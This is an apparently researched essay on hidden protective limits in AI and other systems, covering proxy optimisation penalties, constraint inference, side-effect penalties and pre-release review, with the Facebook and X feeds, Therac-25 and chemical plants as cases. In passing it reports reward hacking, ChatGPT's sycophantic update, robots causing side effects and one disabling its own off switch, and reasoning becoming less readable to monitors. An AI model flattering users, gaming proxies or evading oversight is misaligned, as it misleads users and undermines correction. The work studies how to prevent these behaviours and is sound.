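The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from the base policy. It grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave once in a million times, KL is about 14 and χ² is about a million.

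In the three-answer example, with the original frequencies as the base policy, the proxy correlates with acceptability at 0.88. Always giving answer A has a χ² of about 1, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations (the actual gain is 1.0). Always giving C has a higher proxy score but a χ² of 49, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations (the actual loss is 2.2). A designer who maximised the right-hand side of the bound would prefer A to C without knowing what was wrong with C.

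Chi-squared also closes the loophole in the heavy-tailed example. The two exploits have a χ² of about 90,000 and 90 million, so the rarer one now gets the larger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings. In all five, the optimised policy earned less true reward than its base policy without a penalty, but more with the best-tuned penalty. In the traffic setting, true reward (in thousands) was −2.3 for the base policy, −57.4 with no penalty and about −1.2 with the best one. The chatbot setting is weaker evidence because it used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further by training against the worst proxy consistent with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case results.

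The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation, as well as what it does there. X has a similar problem because each recommended post is a small change, but the resulting follows can alter a user's feed for years.

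If the base policy is a feed with the social-graph filter, it shows only posts that someone in F(u) wrote or reshared. A new feed that shows even one other post has an infinite χ², and the bound no longer guarantees anything. A strict penalty would therefore have preserved the filter even if nobody knew what it was for. It would also have blocked every benefit of opening the feed, so a company that wanted those benefits would have needed to test some strangers' posts first and build a new base policy from the results.

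Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to very capable systems. In their model, a system that fully optimises a fixed, outcome-based proxy does worse than one acting at random, unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The designers must specify which alternatives are acceptable whenever their first choices are unavailable, so if even the easiest outcome to achieve is possible in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs about a million times as much information. Under what they call Goldilocks' Law, a system that optimises a suitable proxy, with a soft constraint to stay close to its starting behaviour, does better than the starting behaviour alone.

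The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of similar ones. People and trained models generalise, and the extension that allows for generalisation covers only an extreme form of it. The argument supports limiting optimisation better than it supports any forecast of catastrophe.

### The cases compared

Facebook and X enlarged F. OpenAI's sycophantic update instead changed U, because the primary reward signal had penalized flattery. In simple problems, a limit on harm leads to the same choice as a penalty equal to the harm multiplied by the limit's shadow price. But a penalty, unlike a limit, no longer prevents the harmful option once another reward for that option exceeds it. Models' reasoning became less readable mainly because training increased their search power, giving them more ways to reach an answer.

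| Case | What changed | Who knew of the protection | How the loss showed | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | Options: posts from strangers became eligible | The company, in writing, by August 2020 | User complaints; no published test isolates the filter | The rule can return, as it has for US teenagers who choose it, but friends now post less |
| X's feed | Options, together with the ranker | Engineers described a second-hand version as a quality safeguard in 2023 | Outside experiments on political views and angry posts | The Following tab restores the rule but not users' old follow lists |
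| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Reward weights | The goal was on record, but apparently not the signal that enforced it | Users posted flattering replies within days | Yes, in about a day, though the restored model was already somewhat sycophantic |
| Readable reasoning | Search power, through training and design | Researchers at several companies, by 2025 | Measurements by developers and AISI | Partly, in experiments |

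The loss was easiest to see where users could read the harmful output themselves. Losses are harder to see in a feed, because each user sees only one feed and has nothing to compare it with. Reversal was easiest where the company had kept a file of the system's whole state.

### Where the model fits feeds poorly

In the model, the old options are assumed to remain available after F grows. On Facebook, posts from friends were already becoming scarcer, so the company was partly replacing them. People who write posts also respond to the ranker. If exploitative posts rank highest, people write more of them and the distribution of E gets worse, which a calculation with fixed distributions cannot capture.

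A hundred million posts also amount to fewer than 100 million independent draws, because many are near-copies and simpler software discards most posts before the ranker scores any. If the effective number were one million, the winner's true value in the normal example would be about 3.4 instead of 4.0. Heavy tails also fit some feeds better than others. A count of reshares has no upper limit, but X's score is a weighted sum of probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so it can never reach the equivalent of 540.

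There is also no single V. Users disagree about what is valuable, and a post's effect can depend on the posts before it, so the tenth angry post in a feed may do more harm than the first. The feed is not simply the highest-scoring posts in order, because some rules spread out posts by the same author.

The most important gap may be that followed accounts are not a random sample. Suppose their posts are worth d standard deviations more to the user on average than strangers' posts, with everything else as in the first normal example. The best of 1,500 followed posts has a true value of 2.4 + d and a score of 4.8 + d. The best of 100 million strangers' posts still has a true value of 4.0 and a score of 8.1. If d is between about 1.6 and 3.3, the stranger's post usually wins on score while being worth less to the user. Opening the feed then lowers true value even when errors are light-tailed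 and independent.

Nobody has measured d directly. On X, Milli and colleagues found that readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but not its political ones. The algorithmic feed also had a different ranker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wider choice, but it suggests that d may be below the threshold for most subjects and closer to it for politics.

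## Inferring unstated constraints from behaviour and surroundings

If nobody wrote down what a limit protects, engineers can't look it up before removing the limit. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to infer such information from other evidence. Some use the state in which people have left their surroundings, and others use the opportunities that skilled people pass up. A third group discourages a system from changing more than its task requires, without trying to learn what matters. None of this work concerns feeds, so applying it to the social-graph filter is a thought experiment.

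### What an intact vase reveals

Suppose a household robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and its owner, Alice, has forgotten to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it.

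Their algorithm needs the state s₀ that the robot finds, a model of how actions change the room, and a list of features that might matter, such as broken vases and carpets. It also needs assumptions about where Alice started and how long she has been acting. From these it estimates θ, the weights Alice puts on the features. Shah and colleagues assume that she nearly always picks an action that is much better for her, and chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good. The robot did not watch her, so it has to consider everything she might have done:

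p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The sum runs over all the pasts that end in s₀, and the algorithm adjusts θ to make the total as high as possible.

An invented example shows how the evidence builds up. Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could walk straight through the vase or go round it on the left or the right. That makes 243 possible pasts, of which 32 leave the vase intact. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes straight 60% of the time and takes each detour 20% of the time, so each of the 32 pasts has a probability of 0.2⁵ and their total is about 1%. If she does care, she goes straight only 2% of the time, and the total is about 90%. The intact vase is therefore about 88 times as likely if she cares. An intact vase after ten crossings would be about 7,800 times as likely.

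The robot then pursues the reward Alice specified plus a weighted version of the reward it inferred. Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. One robot followed only the specified reward. Another was penalized for any change in the features. The third was penalized for making states harder to reach, as measured by relative reachability.

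| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
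| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for any change broke the train immediately, so that its position would stop changing.

In the last test, Alice's route never went near the vase, so the vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave it almost no weight, and the robot walked through it. But the robot avoided the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because some of the possible histories it then considered took her past the vase.

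The robot also has to estimate how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what not to do but gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much.

Going through every possible past is practical only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sample pasts instead. Their algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state, then forwards again under its current estimate of what the person wants. If the vase is intact in the backward runs and broken in the forward ones, the algorithm lowers the value it assigns to a broken vase.

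In tests on simulated robot bodies, the algorithm saw a single snapshot of a "cheetah" balancing on its front leg and learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. It did less well at running backwards, scoring 5,730 from one snapshot, compared with 13,361 for a robot that had learned from the true reward. A crude method that just rewards resembling the snapshot scored 12,443 at running backwards, but it learned nothing like the balancing.

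These tests were about copying skills. Lindner and colleagues reproduced the original algorithm's successes in the gridworlds using hand-written features, but did not test whether their own algorithm could identify things to avoid in the larger environments. They also found the backward models hard to train.

### A limit that nobody could break

To apply this to the filter, let Alice be a Facebook user in 2010 and let s₀ be her feed, which held only what her friends, Pages and groups had supplied. She had no setting that would add recommended posts from strangers. Her feed would have looked the same whether or not she wanted such posts, so the ratio that was 88 for the vase is exactly 1 here, however many years of feeds the algorithm examines.

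Shah and colleagues point out that their algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human effort doesn't keep it there. The same problem arises with Surden's example of paper court files, where the labour of searching the files protected people whether or not anyone respected their privacy. Lindner and colleagues say that an algorithm must separate what a person couldn't control from what she arranged on purpose, and by that standard an algorithm that infers nothing from the filter is working correctly.

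Facebook's engineers are more promising candidates for Alice's role, because they could have removed the filter. An algorithm that took engagement as their goal might infer that they kept the filter because they valued it for some other reason. For the early years this would be a mistake, since opening the feed would then have gained almost nothing. The inference would still have favoured keeping the filter, much as the robot avoided the distant vase when it knew less about Alice.

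The method could have found limits that users did maintain, such as blocking certain accounts and keeping some conversations in private groups. Even these would be hard to interpret, because Lindner and colleagues assume that one person's choices produced the observed state, but a user's feed also depends on everyone she follows, the company and its advertisers.

### Routes that experts pass up

A record of behaviour contains more information than a snapshot. In inverse constraint learning, an algorithm receives examples of what experts did and the reward they were pursuing. It then looks for places they avoided even though going there would have earned more reward.

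*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. A simulator rewards reaching a goal quickly, so a robot trained there takes the lower bridge. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, so experts take the longer route over the upper one. A robot that observes this detour can infer, without knowing anything about lions, that it should avoid the lower bridge.

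Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a calculation. An expert takes a route ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a region removes routes from Z, which makes every remaining route more likely. The best explanation is therefore the region that removes the most probability without removing any route an expert took.

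In a small example, a grid has three routes from start to goal, and each step subtracts one point. Ten experts all take the top route.

| Route | Steps | Expected share, nothing forbidden | Expected share, middle forbidden | Experts who took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 87.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Top | 6 | 11.9% | 98.2% | 10 |
| Bottom | 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0 |

Forbidding the middle multiplies the combined likelihood of the ten choices by about 1.5 billion. Forbidding the bottom as well multiplies it by only another 1.2. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the improvement becomes too small, so it forbids the middle and leaves the bottom open. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid everything the experts hadn't done.

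The bottom route may also be closed, but experts would almost never want to take it, so their absence is hardly evidence that it is closed. Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on 100 demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid. It found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was on the right and nobody had a reason to make that move.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm first learned a reward from people who crossed the same space without the obstacle, then correctly inferred that something stood in the middle. It also wrongly marked three clear squares as blocked.

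The method has two further weaknesses. It never forbids a route that appears in the demonstrations, so one careless expert who breaks a constraint can keep the method from finding it. The inferred constraints also depend on having the right reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, which is why researchers usually assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

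### From grids to robots

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidate regions with a neural network that rates each action in each situation from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between teaching a robot to collect as much reward as it can under the current ratings and lowering the network's ratings for things the robot does but the experts don't. A small penalty on low ratings keeps the network from forbidding too much. The learned constraints also worked for robots with different bodies or different rewards.

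However, a robot that doesn't yet know the constraint may break it during training. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations. From these, the algorithm learns how the robot responds to commands. It then simulates slight variations on the demonstrated behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats them as forbidden because the expert would otherwise have chosen them. In simulated control tasks, this recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed records.

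Other recent work covers a wider range of constraints and uses. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical rules about the order of events and tests them in newly generated environments. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to balance caution against high-reward routes that may include unsafe steps.

Even better algorithms can't infer limits on routes that nobody wants to take. Zhang and colleagues rely on a condition that gives a limit a shadow price of zero wherever the expert stays strictly inside it, so their method can detect only limits that experts press against.

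### Finding the filter but not its purpose

Inverse constraint learning could probably have found the social-graph filter. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include what is impossible as well as what people forbid. In their example, a generic model of cars includes speeds up to 500 km/h and acceleration up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, while a particular engine can't accelerate faster than 4 m/s². The calculation is the same for both limits, so it works even if nobody chose to avoid the missing option, as long as the model contains that option.

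An engineer could have applied the algorithm to Facebook's feed in 2016, treating the feed as the expert, predicted engagement as the reward and every public post as an option. If the feed consistently left out strangers' posts that scored higher than anything in it, the algorithm would have inferred a ban on them. In 2010 it would have inferred no ban, because strangers' posts scored so low that the filter, like the closed bottom route, excluded only options that would not have been chosen anyway.

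But Facebook's engineers already knew the rule, since they had written it. They lacked evidence about whether it prevented harm, and this calculation can't provide any. People might avoid a bridge because of a lion or a toll gate, so an empty bridge doesn't show that crossing is dangerous. Similarly, a ban on strangers' posts keeps out good recipes along with vicious rumours, so the absence of those posts doesn't show that they were harmful.

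Users would make poor experts here. Before the feed opened to recommended posts, they could neither accept nor refuse them there. Where people can find strangers' posts by other means, as on Bluesky, they often do, and a single interaction with such a post in the demonstrations would rule out a ban on them.

OpenAI's sycophantic update suits the method better. Before the release, engineers could have used the older model's answers as demonstrations and the new thumbs-up signal as the reward. The algorithm would have inferred a constraint wherever the older model regularly avoided flattering answers that users would have rated highly. The constraint would have been incomplete, because the older model was already somewhat sycophantic, and it wouldn't have proved that flattery was harmful. But the engineers would have had a list of behaviours that the new signal was about to encourage.

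### Penalties that need no list

A side-effect penalty discourages a system from making many kinds of unnecessary change, without trying to identify what people care about. At each step, a robot receives its task reward minus β·d, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the penalty's strength. A large task reward can still outweigh the penalty, so a robot may break eggs to make an omelette but not a vase to save a few steps.

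Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options:

d = average over all states s of max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state and s′ is the baseline. R(x; y) measures how easily the robot can get from x to y, and is 0 if it can't get there. Suppose a world has 100 states, all within easy reach at the baseline. If pushing a box into a corner puts 30 of them permanently out of reach, d is 0.3. Pushing the box somewhere less awkward might give a d of 0.05.

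If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one gridworld, the robot removed a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt so that a hungry diner couldn't eat it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the vase method to have the same fault, because it too treats the starting state as desirable.

A different fault appears if the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted. One robot earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the robot. The researchers instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and projected both futures forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests. A simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed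 the box test because it was the same for any irreversible change, large or small.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the robot's ability to pursue other goals. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could earn from goal i after taking action a in state s, then

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. This matters when a robot can disable its own off switch. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, because disabling the switch preserves abilities the robot would otherwise lose.

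Turner and colleagues call the method attainable utility preservation. They chose the other goals at random, and five were enough. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so even meaningless goals can reveal the damage. The full method got the best outcome in all five of their gridworlds, while an earlier form of relative reachability did so in three and a robot with no penalty did so in two. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to large, randomly generated worlds, where the agent needed only a single random goal to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

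Both penalties work only if the agent can safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so a penalty relative to that baseline would not penalize the car for spilling coffee. The penalty can also be too strong. In the 2019 tests, a robot with too strong a penalty never went to its goal.

If developers can name a harm, they can penalise it directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted favours that could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising such damage cut its rate among the riskiest favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (down from 77.5% to 70.5%). A penalty would not have helped with the filter unless someone had already identified the harm.

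### Opening the feed as a side effect

The penalties apply to a robot's actions within a fixed world, but engineers opened the feed by changing the system itself. To apply the penalties here, we can treat opening the feed as the action and keeping the filter as doing nothing.

Relative reachability would have given the change little or no penalty. When the feed opened, the posts it had previously shown were still available, so no old feed became unreachable. The possible harm came from new options, which the formula ignores.

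The measure might have caught some later losses. X's algorithm changed whom people followed, and restoring the old list would take a lot of unfollowing. A version of the measure that counts extra steps would penalize this if the engineers' model predicted the new follows. The measure would have missed much of the decline in friends' posts, because that decline was already under way and would also appear in the baseline.

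Attainable utility preservation would probably have imposed a large penalty on removing the filter. A ranker that can choose from every public post is better able to pursue almost any goal, such as lengthening visits, promoting one account or shifting opinion. One of the more plausible harms of removing the filter is that the owner gains more power over what people see, and the method could have detected this without anyone having to describe it.

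The penalty, however, would have measured the change in the ranker's abilities rather than harm to users. It would also have applied to a feature that translated foreign friends' posts. A penalty strong enough to preserve the filter might have blocked many useful features, so it would work better as a warning than as a veto. Even a warning requires a model of what the ranker could do with the new posts, which is hard to build before anyone has tried ranking them.

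### Evidence that arrives after the change

People's behaviour is more informative when they have a choice. The algorithm that learned from Alice's vase could treat a user's switch to X's chronological feed as evidence of a preference, but only because the default feed had already lost its filter. A company could collect such evidence before changing the feed for everyone by offering a small group the choice.

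People's choices are still an uncertain guide to what is good for them. Shah and colleagues model Alice as choosing nearly the best action by her own standards, and inverse constraint learning treats its demonstrators as experts. Under these assumptions, someone who keeps stopping at infuriating posts must want them. Engagement rankers rely on much the same inference, so an algorithm that learned constraints from clicks would tend to permit whatever the ranker already promotes.

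Blocking an account or switching tabs is better evidence, because it takes some effort and often goes against what the app encourages. But many people who dislike a feed never change its settings, so an algorithm that relied on these actions would miss their objections.

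## Reviewing and testing a change before release

Engineers can also look for a lost protection by studying the change that might remove it. Other industries have done this for decades, usually in response to accidents. In one of the best-documented cases, a manufacturer left out a protection that had been hiding a fault.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six known patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

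The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running in a dangerous state, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. Its hardware could work safely without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks. It also reused software routines from the earlier machines.

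If an operator entered a treatment and then corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, a software fault could make the machine miss part of the correction and fire the beam with mismatched settings. After this happened for the second time at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, AECL reproduced the error and measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

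The Therac-20 had the same fault but had injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a treatment triggered the same bug, and the protective circuits then stopped the beam from turning on. Some of the blown fuses, which had seemed a nuisance, had probably prevented overdoses.

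The interlocks only partly fit the definition of an unstated constraint. AECL knew they were safety devices, but nobody had recorded that the software depended on them. Because of that dependence, the software's good record on the older machine was weak evidence that it would be safe without them. Similarly, a ranker's good record behind a social-graph filter is weak evidence that it would be safe without the filter. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

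The example of Borger's fuses suggests that engineers can test a limit inexpensively before removing it, by recording how often it acts and what it stops. For example, a feed company could have its ranker score strangers' posts without showing them to users, then ask reviewers to read the posts that would have ranked highest.

AECL eventually had to add hardware. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* called for ten hardware changes, most significantly interlocks. Leveson and Turner also advise designers to record why they made each decision, so that nobody accidentally undoes it in a later version.

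### Management of change

Chemical plants have a formal procedure for this problem, called management of change. In the United States it became a legal duty under OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the federal workplace safety agency. According to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a company must consider five things before it changes a hazardous process:

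- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- how long the change will take or last
- who has to authorise it

The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for an identical one, so most maintenance needs no review.

Changes in procedure also need review. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes a refinery in Washington state where a power cut left a drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. About 37 hours later, the staff decided to open the drum because the sensors on its outer surface read 230°F instead of the usual 800°F. The readings were correct for the surface, but the core was still hot and would have taken weeks to cool. The escaping vapour caught fire and killed six people. No engineer had attended the meeting where the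 staff planned the opening.

A closer parallel to the social-graph filter comes from a plant in Geismar, Louisiana. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) concerns two reboilers, heat exchangers that supply a distillation column. In the original 1967 design, pipes connected both reboilers to the column, and a relief valve on top of the column protected all three from excess pressure. The pipes had no valves, so nobody could cut a reboiler off from the relief valve.

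This layout meant shutting down the column whenever the reboilers needed cleaning. In 2001 the owner, Williams, installed valves so that one reboiler could run while workers cleaned the other. The valves worked as intended, but closing them would also isolate a reboiler from the relief valve.

Williams started its management-of-change review only after the plant was running with the new valves. Staff from six departments filled in a checklist. They answered that the valves didn't need to be locked open, that existing procedures were adequate and that the change needed no fuller hazard analysis. CSB found that they had focused on the paperwork and maintenance for the new valves rather than on how the valves affected the rest of the process.

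Twelve years later, on 13 June 2013, someone, probably a supervisor looking for a blockage, let hot water into a reboiler that had been offline for 16 months. The water heated liquid propane trapped inside, which expanded and burst the reboiler about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

Geismar shows that a legal duty to review changes does not guarantee that anyone will think about them. A trial of a few weeks would not have revealed the danger, because the new valves had worked for 12 years. An engineer could have found it in an afternoon by tracing the path from each reboiler to the relief valve.

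### Working backwards from possible losses

Reviewers can do that tracing with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook*. The method builds on Leveson's view that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system and not only from broken parts. At the Geismar plant, for example, the reboiler could burst even if every part worked as designed.

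Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning and applied it to a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. Their example follows the usual steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as injury to a person or damage to the drone.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One is flying too close to an obstacle.
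3. Turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.
4. Work out who or what controls the system, and how each control action could be unsafe. The drone might fail to steer away from a tree, steer when there is no tree, steer too late, or steer too weakly.
5. Ask what could cause each unsafe action, and derive requirements that would prevent it.

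STPA normally uses a diagram of the controllers and the information they receive. A trained neural network has no separate part for avoiding trees, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the flight into stages and tested each one under changed conditions.

In still air the drone got past a single tree on all 20 flights, a 100% success rate, but it also broke the 0.25-metre rule. As the wind rose, the success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The drone's success in the basic test had depended on calm air. The researchers recommend either keeping it out of stronger winds or training it in them, but they don't report whether the extra training worked. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 flights in each condition.

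STPA can cover losses other than crashes. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values. They applied the method to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automated insulin system and a text-to-image generator, and found that its steps worked with some adaptation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of a city that treats the wrongful denial of welfare benefits as the loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for advanced AI, including one that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. That constraint would apply to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a safeguard that can weaken as models improve.

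Google's reliability engineers have also adopted STPA for the company's own software, according to an article published by USENIX, a computing association. But most of the evidence in machine learning comes from case studies by people who favour the method. These studies show that STPA identifies plausible hazards, but they don't show that it reduces accidents. The method is also slow, and for the insulin system, Rismani met the researchers monthly for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls the process labour-intensive and notes that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

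### How a good average hides a loss

A drone can complete every flight while passing too close to trees, and its completion rate won't show the problem. Averages make such problems easy to miss. If rare cases make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them halves from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which a small gain on common cases can completely offset.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example of post-training making a model less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Post-training taught GPT-4 to follow instructions and behave acceptably, but on a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Its average exam score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%.

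Pretraining had produced the calibration as a by-product, because a model has to assign sensible probabilities to predict text well. Anyone who used those probabilities to decide which answers to check would have lost a useful warning, and the exam scores would not have shown the loss.

OpenAI described a related problem in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors.

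Compression has a similar effect on rare cases. Engineers often prune a neural network, deleting many of its connections so that it takes less computing power to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues trained groups of pruned and unpruned networks to classify images. The two groups had similar overall accuracy, but the pruned networks did disproportionately worse on unusual images and on types of image that were rare in the training data.

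To find the affected images, Hooker and colleagues took each group of networks' most common answer for each image and picked out every image where the two differed. This method needs no correct labels, so a company could use it on new data. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in compressed language models. The models' accuracy hardly changed because about as many answers flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

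### Tests that can reveal a loss

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much it improves the main target. For a feed, the target might be time spent and the guardrail might be reports of abuse.

Teams often treat a guardrail as passed when a trial finds no significant difference, but a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If one user in 1,000 suffers some harm each month, a trial needs about 1.6 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise. With 50,000 in each, the expected counts would be 50 cases in one group and 55 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. A better rule is to release the change only if the trial rules out an unacceptable increase. The largest platforms have enough users to do this.

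**Long holdouts** can reveal effects that appear only after people have adapted. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied such effects in search advertising. Showing more adverts raises revenue at first, but users who see many poor ones learn to ignore them. The researchers showed groups of users different adverts for months, then showed everyone the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. Google later halved the number of adverts on mobile searches.

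The last step of that design would suit feeds particularly well. After several months, a company could give both groups the same followed-accounts feed and see whether they still differed. This would directly test the lasting effect of changed follow lists, which was inferred from the experiment on X. Even a long holdout, like Twitter's chronological one, misses effects that spread to everyone. Assigning whole regions or communities instead of individuals would reduce this problem but make the estimates less precise.

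When several changes arrive together, engineers can test versions that each leave out one of them. In the hypothetical case of three reward changes that made a chatbot flatter users only in combination, testing each change alone would find nothing, but removing any one from the full set would stop the flattery. The team would learn that the problem comes from the three changes together rather than from any one alone.

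A component that engineers remove may be a safeguard. Running the Therac-20's software in an empty room with the interlocks disconnected could have exposed the fault before AECL reused the code. A test of a feed should use the same ranker the feed will use after release, because the harm from removing the filter can depend on the ranker, as it did in Saeed and colleagues' simulation.

**Detecting invariants.** Guardrails cover only what someone has thought to measure. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that partly addresses this problem in software by finding likely invariants. An invariant is a property that always holds at a particular point in a program, such as a list being in order. Programmers rely on many invariants they never write down, so someone who edits the code later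 can easily break one.

Daikon runs the program many times, records the values of its variables and checks a long list of possible properties against them. It discards any property that fails even once or that could easily have held by chance. If a variable can take ten equally likely values including zero, there is a 35% chance of no zeros in 10 records but only a 0.5% chance in 50, so 50 records without a zero would be enough for Daikon to report that the variable is never zero.

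A similar tool could have examined the logs of an early Facebook feed. If the logs recorded which account had supplied each post, the tool would have found that every post came from an account the reader had chosen. A trial of recommended posts would have broken this rule immediately. Like the algorithms that infer constraints from behaviour, the tool would have found the rule without determining whether it protected anyone. But it can list only the invariants a proposed change breaks, which gives reviewers a much shorter list than every regularity in the system.

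**Comparing successive models.** A chatbot's behaviour is too varied to check with simple invariants, so researchers compare versions. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure larger than a set threshold. In its example, three successive models correctly tell people to seek urgent medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. Testers can identify such a shift this way only if they have thought to measure that behaviour.

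In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried to find differences that nobody had specified. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts.

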